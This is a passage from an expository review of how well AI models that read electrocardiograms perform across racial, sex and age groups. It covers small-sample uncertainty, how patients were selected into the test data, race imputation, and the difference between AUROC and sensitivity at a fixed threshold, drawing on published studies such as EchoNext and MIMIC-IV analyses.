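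### Joining and merging race categories in MIMIC-IV

For their external test, Zhou, Hao and colleagues took each patient's race from the linked MIMIC-IV hospital records and merged the hospital's dozens of detailed categories into six groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic, White, other and unknown.

The merging involves choices on which researchers differ. *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram* (2026), a study of pulse signals from light sensors, merged similar categories in MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital:

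| Entry in the hospital record | Group in Zhou, Hao and colleagues | Group in *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram* |
|---|---|---|
| Patient declined to answer | Unknown | Other |
| Unable to obtain | Unknown | Other |
| Caribbean Island | Black (entry reads "Black/Caribbean Island") | Other |
| White – Brazilian | White | White |
| Middle Eastern | Not listed | White |
| American Indian/Alaska Native | Other | Other |
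| More than one race | Other | Other |

The second scheme's "other" group combines American Indian patients with patients who declined to answer, so a result for that group does not describe any actual population. The first scheme at least keeps the unknown entries separate, which is why the low AUROC for those patients is visible.

*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* gives a detailed breakdown of the larger patient groups in MIMIC-IV-ECHO, a set of heart ultrasounds from the same hospital. Of the 762 Black patients, 660 were African American, 69 were Cape Verdean, 18 were from Caribbean islands and 15 were recorded as African. Of the 115 Asian patients, 66 were recorded as Chinese, 10 as South East Asian, 8 as Asian Indian and 1 as Korean, and the other 30 had no further detail, so a result for "Asian" patients mostly describes Chinese patients.

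Merging groups can hide a model's poor performance in one of them. If a model had a sensitivity of 50% for the Cape Verdean patients and 80% for the other Black patients, and the disease were equally common in both, its sensitivity for all Black patients would be 77%. But without merging, the researchers would have to draw conclusions from 69 Cape Verdean patients, only some of whom had the disease, or from a single Korean patient. Publishing the detailed counts alongside the merged results would at least show readers who is in each group.

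A second MIMIC-IV study, *Manifold-Informed Neural Networks for Low-Label ECG Electrolyte Inference* (2026), merged the categories further. Its model uses the ECG and clinical information to classify a patient's blood potassium, calcium or magnesium as low, normal or high. The study reports results for White, Black, Hispanic and "other" patients, so any Asian patients must be in the last group or missing from the comparison. For potassium, the model's macro-F1 scores for these groups were 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, respectively. Macro-F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity and predictive value, averaged over the three classes. The study found no statistically significant differences between its demographic groups.

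However, its group sizes are too large for its test set. It lists about 12,000 White, 3,000 Black, 1,500 Hispanic and 2,000 other cases, or 18,500 in total. The potassium test set has 1,445 recordings from 728 patients, and the training, validation and test sets together have only 14,485 recordings. If the test set has the same racial mix as the listed cases, about 117 of its recordings are from Hispanic patients, and about 11 of those show high potassium.

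The paper's margins of error have a similar problem. The score of 0.60 for Hispanic patients has a margin of 0.03, but this is the spread between five versions of the model, each trained from a different random starting point. It reflects chance during training but not how much the score would change with a different sample of Hispanic patients, which is the main uncertainty in a small group.

### How many diseased patients a test needs

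Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, so the size of the whole group can be misleading. For a true sensitivity *p* and *n* patients with the disease, about 95% of samples will give a measured sensitivity within

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a model's true sensitivity is 80% and a group has 20 diseased patients, the standard error is 0.089 and the 95% range for the measured sensitivity is about 62% to 98%. Narrowing that range tenfold, to about 78% to 82%, takes a hundred times as many diseased patients, or 2,000.

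The smallest groups can produce impressive numbers by chance. Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, tested a model for weakly pumping hearts on 4,092 patients from three American sites. Their published percentages imply these numbers of patients:

| Group | Patients | With the disease | Detected | Sensitivity |
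|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,548 | 209 | 162 | 77.5% |
| Hispanic | 820 | 71 | 59 | 83.1% |
| Black | 442 | 57 | 50 | 87.7% |
| Asian | 125 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 46 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 11 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Other or multiple | 70 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Unknown or declined | 30 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The formula above fails here because it gives a margin of zero when the measured sensitivity is 100%. An exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 100% when the model detects seven out of seven diseased patients, and 2.5% to 100% when it detects one out of one. Ozek and colleagues mark every group with fewer than ten diseased patients and advise caution, which is good practice because a reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that the model works best for the smallest minorities.

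Low scores in small groups are just as uncertain. *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram* (Harmon, Mangold and colleagues, 2023) tested a Mayo Clinic model for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart, on 440 patients with the disease and 6,600 without it. The AUROC was 0.84 overall (95% interval 0.82 to 0.86) and at least 0.81 for white patients, Black patients and patients of other races. For Hispanic patients it was 0.66 (0.42 to 0.90).

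Only 8 of the 241 Hispanic patients had amyloidosis. AUROC compares every diseased patient with every healthy one, which makes 8 × 233 = 1,864 comparisons, but moving just one diseased patient from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUROC by 0.125. The interval includes both 0.5, the score expected from guessing, and 0.84, the overall figure, so the model may be useless for Hispanic patients or may work as well for them as for everyone else.

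Harmon and colleagues suggest that the small sample explains the wide interval, and that the training data may also have contributed, since 93.4% of the original patients were white. More Hispanic patients with amyloidosis would be needed to test these explanations, but the clinic had only eight among its new cases over 32 months.

Researchers also want to know whether a model fails for a combination of characteristics, such as older Black women. Each additional characteristic divides the groups again. The next table starts from Zhou, Hao and colleagues' description of the EchoNext test set. The figures for combined groups are estimates based on the assumptions that every racial group has the same mix of ages and sexes, and that the disease rate within a racial group is the same at every age and in both sexes.

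| Group | Patients | With a weak heart | Change in sensitivity if the model misses one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,442 | 962 | 0.1 points |
| Black | 846 | 163 | 0.6 points |
| Black women | about 425 | about 82 | 1.2 points |
| Black women aged 80 or over | about 66 | about 13 | 8 points |
| Asian | 153 | 25 | 4 points |
| Asian women | about 77 | about 13 | 8 points |
| Asian women aged 80 or over | about 12 | about 2 | 50 points |

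EchoNext is one of the most diverse public ECG datasets, but its test set has too few elderly Asian women to measure how well a model works for them. The training set has more patients from each group, but they can't be used for this check because the model was trained on them.

### No difference found

A study that finds no difference between groups may have had too few patients to detect one. Suppose a model detects 80% of diseased patients in a large group and 60% in a small one, and the test data contain 2,000 diseased patients from the large group and 20 from the small one. A standard significance test would miss this gap more than half of the time.

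Researchers need about 290 diseased patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between sensitivities of 80% and 70%. If one patient in ten has the disease, that means about 2,900 patients per group. A gap of five points requires almost 1,100 diseased patients in each group.

He and colleagues compared women with men and wrote that overlapping confidence intervals confirmed the absence of systematic gender bias. For detecting a weakly pumping heart, the AUROC was 0.92 in both sexes. For detecting an enlarged left ventricle, it was 0.862 in men (0.830 to 0.895) and 0.817 in women (0.749 to 0.878). The difference is 0.045, with a rough 95% interval, calculated from those two ranges, of about −0.03 to 0.12. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a model that performs considerably worse for women.

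Overlap between confidence intervals is a poor test of whether a model performs differently in two groups. If one group has an AUROC of 0.80 (0.76 to 0.84) and another has 0.87 (0.83 to 0.91), the intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.13 and excludes zero. Researchers should therefore calculate an interval for the difference.

Harmon and colleagues' statement that the amyloidosis model is "essentially absent of sex bias" is better supported. The AUROC was 0.85 for men and 0.83 for women, and the same rough calculation gives an interval for the difference of about −0.03 to 0.07. This rules out a very large gap in how well the model ranks patients, but not a modest one. Sensitivity could also still differ between men and women at the threshold the clinic would use.

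The AUROC for Asian patients was 0.84, with an interval of 0.78 to 0.90, compared with 0.83 for all patients. Zhou, Sun and colleagues write that the wide interval reflects the small sample rather than worse performance. The small sample does explain the width, but performance could still be somewhat worse for Asian patients, since the interval extends below 0.83.

To show that a model works about equally well for two groups, researchers can decide in advance how large a gap would matter, such as five percentage points of sensitivity, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. For most racial groups in public ECG data, the interval would be too wide to pass this test, even if the model worked equally well for everyone.

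### Who gets into the test data

A hospital dataset contains only people who reached the hospital and had an ECG. For structural heart disease, researchers usually also require a confirming ultrasound. Doctors decide who gets one, so their decisions affect which patients a model can be tested on.

Blood tests show how strong this selection can be. NT-proBNP is a protein that rises when the heart is under strain, and doctors tend to measure it when they suspect heart failure. Of the 115,921 MIMIC-IV patients in *ECG-LabWAS*, only 13,621 had a usable NT-proBNP result, and it was high in 85% of them. Creatinine is a routine measure of kidney function; 105,986 patients had a result, and it was high in 16% of them. A model tested on NT-proBNP results is therefore tested mainly on people doctors already suspected were ill.

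Zhou, Hao and colleagues started with 103,505 MIMIC-IV patients who had an ECG and a clinical note from the following year. They kept only patients whose notes mentioned an ejection fraction and an ultrasound and whose ECG was complete, which left 37,234. A language model then extracted the ejection fraction from the notes, and the researchers kept the results that agreed with an earlier set of labels. The final test set had 16,017 patients, 15% of the original group.

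Comparing this test set with the broader group of MIMIC-IV patients in *ECG-LabWAS* suggests that the filters changed its composition:

| | ECG and laboratory results | ECG and usable ultrasound result |
|---|---|---|
| White | 65.4% | 73.0% |
| Black | 13.7% | 11.5% |
| Hispanic | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Asian | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Other | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Unknown | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Aged about 60 or over | 52% | 73% |

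Every group except white patients makes up a smaller share of the ultrasound sample. This doesn't prove that doctors order fewer ultrasounds for Black patients with the same symptoms. Patients in the ultrasound sample are much older, and white patients may be older on average. The two studies also assigned patients to racial groups differently. Whatever the cause, the test set has fewer patients from the groups that were already small.

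Other evidence suggests that access to heart tests can differ by race. *RIDDLE* (Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky, 2018) cites a report that doctors refer African American patients less often than white patients for cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor guides a thin tube into the heart. Many people with heart disease are also never diagnosed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues cite community studies in which giving everyone an ultrasound more than doubled the known rate of significant valve disease.

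Unequal testing can make a model look better for the group that doctors test less. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 diseased patients, 40 with obvious symptoms and 60 with mild ones. In each group, the model detects 36 of the obvious cases and 24 of the mild ones, so its true sensitivity is 60% in both.

| Symptoms | Diseased patients in each group | Model detects | Ultrasounds in group A | Ultrasounds in group B |
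|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| Mild | 60 | 24 | 60 | 15 |

In group A, every diseased patient gets an ultrasound, and the measured sensitivity is the correct 60%. In group B, all 40 obvious cases get one, but only 15 of the 60 mild cases do. The model detects 36 of the obvious cases and about 6 of the tested mild ones, so the measured sensitivity is 42 out of 55, or 76%. In an audit, the model would appear to favour group B because 45 of that group's mild cases are missing from the data.

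If the researchers instead counted everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, the test would include those 45 patients with the wrong label. The model would correctly flag about 18 of them, and the audit would count each one as a false alarm. *ECG-LabWAS* uses this convention to describe patients' other illnesses, so anyone without a code for high blood pressure counts as not having it. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to receive a code.

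Harmon and colleagues tested one part of this problem. Their healthy comparison patients had all received an ultrasound, which might have made them sicker than the general population. When they repeated the analysis with comparison patients who had no ultrasound on record, the AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.84 originally. This suggests that the choice of healthy patients mattered little. The analysis doesn't measure how the model performs on people with undiagnosed amyloidosis, because they are not among the 440 cases.

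### Filling in missing race

When a dataset has no race column, researchers could try to impute each patient's race, or guess it from other information. The usual methods match surnames and addresses to census data, but anonymised datasets contain neither surnames nor addresses.

Kim and colleagues used medical history instead. Their neural network used the age, sex and diagnosis codes of patients in Chicago and New York to classify each patient as White, Black, Hispanic or other. It was right for 66.8% of patients, while always guessing "other" would have been right for 53.2%. When the researchers deleted 30% of the information at random, accuracy fell to 64.3%.

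Errors on this scale would hide much of a real gap. In the earlier example, a model has a sensitivity of 80% for 1,000 white patients with a disease and 60% for 200 Black patients with it. Suppose imputation assigns 90% of the white patients and 70% of the Black patients correctly, and the rest to the other group. The imputed Black group would contain 140 Black and 100 white patients. Measured sensitivity would be 68% for this group and 79% for the imputed white group. The 20-point gap would shrink to about 10 points.

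This calculation assumes that imputation errors are unrelated to the model's errors, which is unlikely in heart disease. High blood pressure was the most informative diagnosis code in the network of Kim and colleagues, and it made a guess of Hispanic or Black more likely. The imputed Black group would therefore contain too many people with high blood pressure. High blood pressure also alters the ECG, so a difference in the model's performance might reflect blood pressure rather than race, and it could be larger or smaller than the real difference. Codes for routine check-ups and laboratory visits were informative too, so the guess also depends on how often a person sees a doctor.

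Guessing race from the ECG itself would be even worse, because the same waveform features could determine both a patient's assigned group and the model's prediction.

Imputing race is more defensible when researchers know the true race of some patients from the same hospital, measure how often the guesses are wrong, and correct their estimates for those errors. They can also use each patient's probability of belonging to each group instead of a single guess, which preserves some of the uncertainty. Neither step makes up for having few patients in a group, and both raise the ethical question of whether to infer race for people who declined to state it.

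If only some entries are missing, researchers can calculate the range of results they allow without guessing any of them. Suppose a model detects 40 of 50 diseased patients recorded as Black, a sensitivity of 80%, and 12 of 20 diseased patients whose race is unknown. In the worst case, all 8 undetected patients of unknown race are Black and none of the 12 detected ones are, so the sensitivity is 40 out of 58, or 69%. In the best case, the reverse is true and the sensitivity is 52 out of 62, or 84%. A gap between groups that persists across the whole range can't be due to the missing entries.

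## Do ECG models work less well for some groups?

ECG models usually rank older patients less accurately than younger ones. Differences between women and men, and between racial groups, tend to be smaller and change direction from study to study. Nearly all of this evidence consists of AUROCs, which measure how well a model ranks patients within a group. Two groups with the same AUROC can differ widely in the share of diseased patients the model misses, because a clinic normally applies one threshold to everyone.

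### An early test by race

A model trained almost entirely on white patients might fail for others. *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Noseworthy et al., 2020) tested this for a network that detects a weakly pumping heart, defined as an ejection fraction of 35% or less. Of the 44,959 patients in the network's development data, 96.2% were non-Hispanic white. The test data came from 52,870 other patients who had both an ECG and an ultrasound.

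| Group | Test patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| White, non-Hispanic | 44,524 | 0.931 |
| Black | 651 | 0.937 |
| Asian | 557 | 0.961 |
| Hispanic | 331 | 0.937 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 223 | 0.938 |

No group had a lower AUROC than white patients, though the four smaller groups can't have included many people with a weak heart. The five groups total 46,286 patients, so about one in eight test patients belongs to none of them.

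The researchers then trained a network on the white patients alone, and its AUROC was at least 0.930 in every group. They trained a separate network to sort patients into five racial categories from the ECG. Its AUROC was 0.84 for recognising Black patients and 0.76 for white patients, both well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The waveform contains information related to race, but a network trained only on white patients still ranked other patients well. Both results can hold if a weak heart changes the ECG in much the same way in every group, even if healthy people's ECGs differ between groups. These results apply to one disease that has a strong effect on the ECG.

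### When a lower disease rate looks like worse performance

Elias, Poterucha and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning Electrocardiographic Analysis for Detection of Left-Sided Valvular Heart Disease*, developed a model to detect a narrowed aortic valve, a leaking aortic valve and a leaking mitral valve. It had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 73%.

*Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease*, a review by Mihan, Pandey and Van Spall (2024), reports results by group from a study of 77,163 patients who had an ECG and then an ultrasound within a year. AUROC was 0.81 for patients aged 18 to 60 and 0.73 for those over 80.

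The review also states that the model performed worse in Black patients than in white patients, citing a "prevalence detected" of 4.4% and 10%. Prevalence is the share of a group that has a disease, and it can differ between groups even if the model is equally good in both. The next table applies the model's overall sensitivity and specificity to two invented groups of 1,000 patients with these disease rates.

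| | 10% have the disease | 4.4% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 100 | 44 |
| Detected | 78 | 34 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 78% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 243 | 258 |
| Specificity | 73% | 73% |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 12% |

The model detects fewer cases in the second group because the disease is rarer there. This difference in prevalence alone halves the positive predictive value.

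If "prevalence detected" instead means the share of patients the model flagged, the two percentages are still not evidence of a racial gap in performance, because we would expect the model to flag a smaller share of patients in a group with less disease. Mihan and colleagues cite no AUROC, sensitivity or specificity by race for this model, and the abstract of the original paper gives no results by race either.

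They may still reflect something important about care. Black patients in the study may have been younger, or doctors may have ordered their ultrasounds for different reasons. Comparing disease rates among patients of the same age and with the same symptoms would help separate these explanations.

### EchoNext across hospitals and groups

EchoNext, published in *Nature* in 2025, is a much larger model for structural heart disease. Its developers used more than a million pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds from over 230,000 patients at eight hospitals in the New York area. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.85 at those hospitals and 0.78 to 0.80 in other health systems. The trade publication JUCM reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the model.

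EchoNext's developers say it performs consistently across racial and ethnic groups, and a test of a smaller related model, EchoNext-Mini, provides some outside support for this. EchoNext-Mini has the same architecture but was trained on the public EchoNext dataset. Its inputs are the waveform, age, sex and five standard ECG measurements, but not race. Otabor and colleagues ran it, without retraining, on 45,878 MIMIC-IV patients in Boston who had an ultrasound within a year after an ECG.

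The researchers first ran the model on its own test set and got the published AUROC of 0.820, so their software was probably working correctly. In Boston the AUROC was 0.790.

| Group | Patients | With the disease | AUROC (95% interval) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 23,569 | 51.4% | 0.778 (0.772–0.784) | 0.89 |
| Women | 22,309 | 42.7% | 0.801 (0.795–0.806) | 0.97 |
| Under 65 | 19,492 | 31.7% | 0.773 (0.766–0.779) | 0.91 |
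| 65 to 79 | 15,360 | 50.9% | 0.751 (0.743–0.758) | 0.84 |
| 80 or over | 11,026 | 69.5% | 0.732 (0.722–0.742) | 0.79 |
| White | 31,775 | 48.3% | 0.786 (0.781–0.791) | 0.93 |
| Black | 6,053 | 47.9% | 0.802 (0.791–0.812) | 0.97 |
| Hispanic | 2,116 | 37.9% | 0.778 (0.758–0.799) | 0.89 |
| Asian | 1,486 | 38.4% | 0.806 (0.783–0.830) | 0.98 |
| Other | 1,706 | 40.7% | 0.802 (0.781–0.823) | 0.97 |
| Unknown | 2,742 | 49.1% | 0.798 (0.781–0.814) | 0.94 |

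AUROC differs by at most 0.028 between racial groups and is slightly higher for Black patients than for white patients. For patients of unknown race, it is close to the average here, whereas Zhou, Hao and colleagues found that this group had the lowest AUROC of any racial group. AUROC falls steadily with age, and Otabor and colleagues note a similar decline in the original EchoNext.

The last column gives the slope, which measures one aspect of calibration. A slope of 1 means that differences in predicted risk match real differences. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. If the model gives one patient ten times another's odds of disease, the real ratio would be about 9 at the slope for women (0.97) and about 6 at the slope for patients aged 80 or over (0.79).

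A slope does not show whether the predictions for a group are too high or too low on average. Across all patients, the mean predicted risk (44.4%) was close to the observed rate (47.2%). But a model could reach that average by underestimating risk in one group and overestimating it in another, so mean predicted and observed risk need to be compared within each group.

EchoNext-Mini also predicts the risk of 11 specific conditions, and its predictions are far too high. The mean predicted risk of a narrowed aortic valve was 40%, but only 5% of patients had one. The same error occurred in the model's own test data, so moving the model to Boston did not cause it. Otabor and colleagues largely corrected the error with a formula based on how common each condition was in the training data. A clinic that treated the uncorrected outputs as real probabilities would misjudge risk in every group.

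Other recent models have also performed about equally well across groups. *Ensemble Deep Learning Algorithm for Structural Heart Disease Screening Using Electrocardiographic Images* (2025) reports that *PRESENT-SHD*, which reads images of ECGs, including smartphone photographs of printouts, performed consistently across demographic subgroups.

### Why older patients may be harder to rank

Performance declines with patient age in the valve model, EchoNext, EchoNext-Mini and a Stanford heart-failure model, which also did worse in young Black patients. However, part of the decline could come from how researchers calculate AUROC within age groups.

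In Boston, all three age groups had a lower AUROC than the full sample's 0.790. This can happen because many comparisons in the full sample pair an old patient who has the disease with a young one who doesn't. These pairs are easy to rank because disease is much more common in old age and the model has each patient's age. Age helps less within an age group; it still helps among patients under 65, who may be 20 or 60, but hardly at all among those over 80. The model could have a lower AUROC in the oldest group even if it detected disease from their waveforms equally well. Comparing diseased and healthy patients of the same age would remove this effect.

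Models may also find it harder to classify ECGs from older patients. *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2023) tested a model for detecting weakly pumping hearts on 42,291 pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds in Leipzig. AUROC was 0.88 overall but lower in patients with a fast heart rate, a wide QRS complex or atrial fibrillation. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm that becomes more common with age. Any of these conditions can distort the features a network uses, or make patients with and without the disease look alike because it occurs in both groups.

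Otabor and colleagues also favour a difference in the mix of patients as the explanation for the age gap. A higher disease rate does not lower AUROC by itself, since AUROC only compares diseased patients with healthy ones. AUROC was 0.796 for outpatients and 0.773 for patients on wards or in intensive care, which is consistent with their explanation because the latter tend to have more wrong with them. If the age gap disappeared among patients with a normal rhythm and a narrow QRS complex, abnormal rhythms and wide QRS complexes would be a likely cause.

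Whatever the explanation, the model's score is less useful for identifying which 80-year-olds need an ultrasound.

### Differences between women and men

EchoNext-Mini's AUROC was slightly higher for women than for men, by 0.023 (approximate 95% interval 0.015 to 0.031), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

*CoAt-Mixer* (2023) reports the opposite for left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, with an AUROC of 0.826 for men and 0.772 for women. These figures come from one model trained on men and another trained on women, so they show how hard the task was for each sex rather than how well a shared model performed for each.

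Hypertrophy was also much more common among the women in that study, at 24% compared with 6% of men. As a result, the measures disagree about which sex the models served better:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| Sensitivity | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| Specificity | 74.4% | 66.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.3% | 40.9% |

A flag was more than twice as likely to be correct for a woman as for a man, even though the women's model missed a larger share of cases and raised more false alarms among healthy patients than the men's model. A study reporting only predictive value would have reached the opposite conclusion from one reporting only AUROC.

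The definition of the disease may contribute to such differences. EchoNext's label for a thick heart wall starts at 1.3 centimetres for both sexes. Women have smaller hearts on average, so a woman's wall has to thicken more, relative to its normal size, before she counts as diseased. A dataset with separate limits for women and men would include milder disease in women, which is probably harder to detect. Researchers should check whether the labels represent the same degree of disease in both sexes before concluding that a model favours one.

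### Do unbalanced training data cause the gaps?

In Boston, EchoNext-Mini's AUROC was highest for Asian patients and lowest for Hispanic patients, although the intervals overlap. Asian patients made up 3% of the patients in its dataset, while Hispanic and white patients each made up about 30%, so a group's share of the training data does not appear to determine performance.

*Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance* (Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea directly by changing the mix of training data. The study used a foundation model, a large network that first learns general patterns from many unlabelled recordings and then a specific task from a smaller labelled set.

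In the first stage, which needs no diagnoses, the network trained on 983,200 ECGs from public collections, including CODE-15% and MIMIC-IV. The program cut each ECG into 600 pieces, each covering a fifth of a second from one lead. It then hid three quarters of the pieces and trained the network to reconstruct the hidden ones.

In the second stage, the researchers trained the network to detect an ejection fraction below 40%, using data from 44,815 patients in three American health systems. They trained one version on ECGs from men, one on ECGs from women, and one on both. They trained three more in the same way, one on ECGs from white patients, one on ECGs from non-white patients, and one on both. All versions had the same number of training ECGs, so differences in performance could not come from the amount of data.

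| Tested on | Trained on both sexes | Trained on men | Trained on women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.875 | 0.882 | 0.864 |
| Men | 0.880 | 0.891 | 0.858 |

| Tested on | Trained on all races | Trained on white patients | Trained on non-white patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Black | 0.916 | 0.925 | 0.908 |
| Asian | 0.925 | 0.907 | 0.900 |
| Other | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.911 |

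The model trained only on men had a higher AUROC for women than the model trained on women. This could be because weak hearts were more common among the men, which may have given the male training set more examples of the disease. Training only on white patients gave the highest AUROC for Black patients. Mixed training gave the highest AUROC for Asian patients, the only one of these results that fits the idea that diverse training data helps.

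These small differences call for caution. The two versions with mixed training should be almost the same, and both test sets have 8,963 patients, but AUROC is about 0.88 for both sexes in the first table and at least 0.91 for every race in the second. Hsieh and colleagues do not explain this gap of about 0.03, which is as large as the biggest effect of changing the training mix.

The published confidence intervals don't answer the question either, because they are too narrow. For women tested with the female-trained version, the interval is 0.862 to 0.867, a width of 0.005. Otabor and colleagues' interval was wider, at 0.008, even though they had ten times as many patients and a much larger share with the disease. The intervals in the training experiment probably mostly reflect variation between training runs, like the potassium model's margins of error.

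On EchoNext data from New York, AUROCs ranged from 0.822 to 0.917 across the combinations of training mix and test group. They varied less within the original health systems, from 0.858 to 0.925.

The experiment shows that a severe imbalance in the second stage does not always produce a large gap in ranking. It does not show that diverse data are unnecessary, because the first stage used recordings from both sexes and several countries, so the network trained on men had already learned from many women's ECGs, though without their diagnoses. The test by Noseworthy and colleagues partly addresses this limitation, because their network was trained only on white patients, without a mixed first stage. However, that test covered only race and the same type of heart disease.

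Results can differ for other tasks. *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2022) found a racial gap in the accuracy of a network that outlines the heart's chambers on scans. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for heart-disease risk factors. In their earlier work, a model trained on a racially balanced dataset had a much smaller gap, but it was less accurate overall because the dataset was small. These results may not carry over to ECGs, because outlining a chamber requires a network to handle many shapes precisely, but they are a good reason not to generalise from one heart condition.

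Groups can differ in disease rate as well as in number of patients. Mihan and colleagues describe a Belgian study of 68,880 patients in which a model was used to detect signs of occasional atrial fibrillation in ECGs with a normal rhythm. Patients with the condition were older, and the model's performance was unstable across test sets. Training on cases and controls matched for age and sex made it more consistent. When age and disease are correlated, a network can learn to recognise age instead of disease. Training on equal numbers of young and old patients, or of men and women, does not prevent this.

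A model can also perform less well at a different hospital. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* (2025) describes a model for leaking heart valves that was developed in China and tested in Boston. AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.754 for the mitral valve, from 0.816 to 0.714 for the aortic valve and from 0.891 to 0.771 for the tricuspid valve. The hospitals differ in their patients, and probably also in their equipment and in how they grade a leak, so the drop cannot be attributed to ethnicity alone.

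How well a model works on patients elsewhere can also depend on where it was developed, even when local results are the same. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Yagi and colleagues with models from four regions that detect weakly pumping hearts. The models from Massachusetts General Hospital and Keio University Hospital in Tokyo both had an AUROC of 0.914 on local patients. On patients from elsewhere, the Massachusetts model scored 0.905 and the Keio model 0.856.

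Hsieh and colleagues suggest that regulators might reconsider strict rules on demographic balance in training data. Their results somewhat support this for models that detect weak hearts, but don't support relaxing the testing of models by group. They warn that groups with similar AUROCs may still differ in calibration and error rates, and that the findings may not apply to other heart conditions.

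### The same AUROC with more missed diagnoses

Suppose there are two invented groups, 1,000 older patients and 1,000 younger ones, whose ECGs can look strongly abnormal, mildly abnormal or normal. In both groups, 60% of diseased patients have a strongly abnormal ECG, 30% a mildly abnormal one and 10% a normal one. Among healthy patients, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. The ECG is therefore equally informative in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.825. Apart from age, the groups differ only in how common the disease is. Half of the older patients have it, compared with a tenth of the younger ones.

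| ECG | Older: diseased / healthy | Risk | Younger: diseased / healthy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly abnormal | 300 / 50 | 86% | 60 / 90 | 40% |
| Mildly abnormal | 150 / 150 | 50% | 30 / 270 | 10% |
| Normal | 50 / 300 | 14% | 10 / 540 | 2% |

A perfectly calibrated model would predict exactly these risks. If a clinic flags everyone with a risk above 30%, it flags both abnormal patterns in older patients but only the strongly abnormal one in younger patients. Sensitivity is then 90% in the older group and 60% in the younger group, while specificity is 60% in the older group and 90% in the younger group. The clinic misses 40% of cases among younger patients, four times the share among older patients, even though the model's AUROC and calibration are the same in both groups.

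Tests of a model that detects weakly pumping hearts show how large the effect can be. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 13,960 American adults with a mean age of 66. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* (Adedinsewo, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested the FDA-cleared version and a newer one on women who were pregnant or had given birth within the past year. These women came from the United States, Israel, Nigeria and Pakistan and had a median age of 31. Both studies used thresholds that the developers had fixed beforehand.

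| Patients and version | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 0.92 | 84.5% |
| Pregnant or postpartum women, cleared version | 0.865 | 46.1% |
| Pregnant or postpartum women, newer version | 0.925 | 64.1% |

Based on the percentages, the cleared version detected 59 of 128 women with a weak heart and missed 69, more than half. Its AUROC of 0.865 does not show this. The newer version ranked the women about as well as the cleared version had ranked American adults, but it missed 36% of the women with the disease, while the cleared version had missed 15.5% of the adults with it.

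Much of the difference probably comes from where the threshold falls. The cleared version's results imply a specificity of roughly 96% among the women, compared with 83.6% among the adults. It therefore raised few false alarms among the women, but it missed many cases. The comparison can't isolate the effect of age or sex, because the groups also differ in pregnancy, country and how researchers selected patients.

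The newer version was trained on data from about 676,000 patients, up from 94,000, and the additional data included about 38,000 women aged 18 to 49. Adding these women's data may have helped, but so may the larger dataset and the new threshold.

*External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) had reported the same problem earlier. The algorithm had an AUROC of 0.82 in a Russian population, but its sensitivity at the original threshold was only 26.9%.

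Even published sensitivities for each group may not show whether a model works less well for some groups. Hsieh and colleagues report that the version trained on white patients had a sensitivity of 83.2% in the full test set and between 84.2% and 86.4% in the four racial groups that make it up. If the same threshold applied to all patients, the overall sensitivity could not be lower than the sensitivity in every group. The researchers may have chosen a separate threshold for each group, which would hide the kind of difference that a clinic using one threshold would see.

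EchoNext-Mini's age gap could therefore reverse if a clinic uses one threshold for everyone. The model's AUROC is lowest among patients aged 80 or over, but many of them probably receive a high predicted risk, because 69.5% of them have the disease and the model takes age into account. The threshold could then miss a larger share of diseased patients under 65, even though their AUROC is the highest of the three age groups. To find out, researchers would need to report sensitivity and specificity for each age group at the threshold the clinic intends to use.

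## Can a model infer sex, age or race from the ECG alone?

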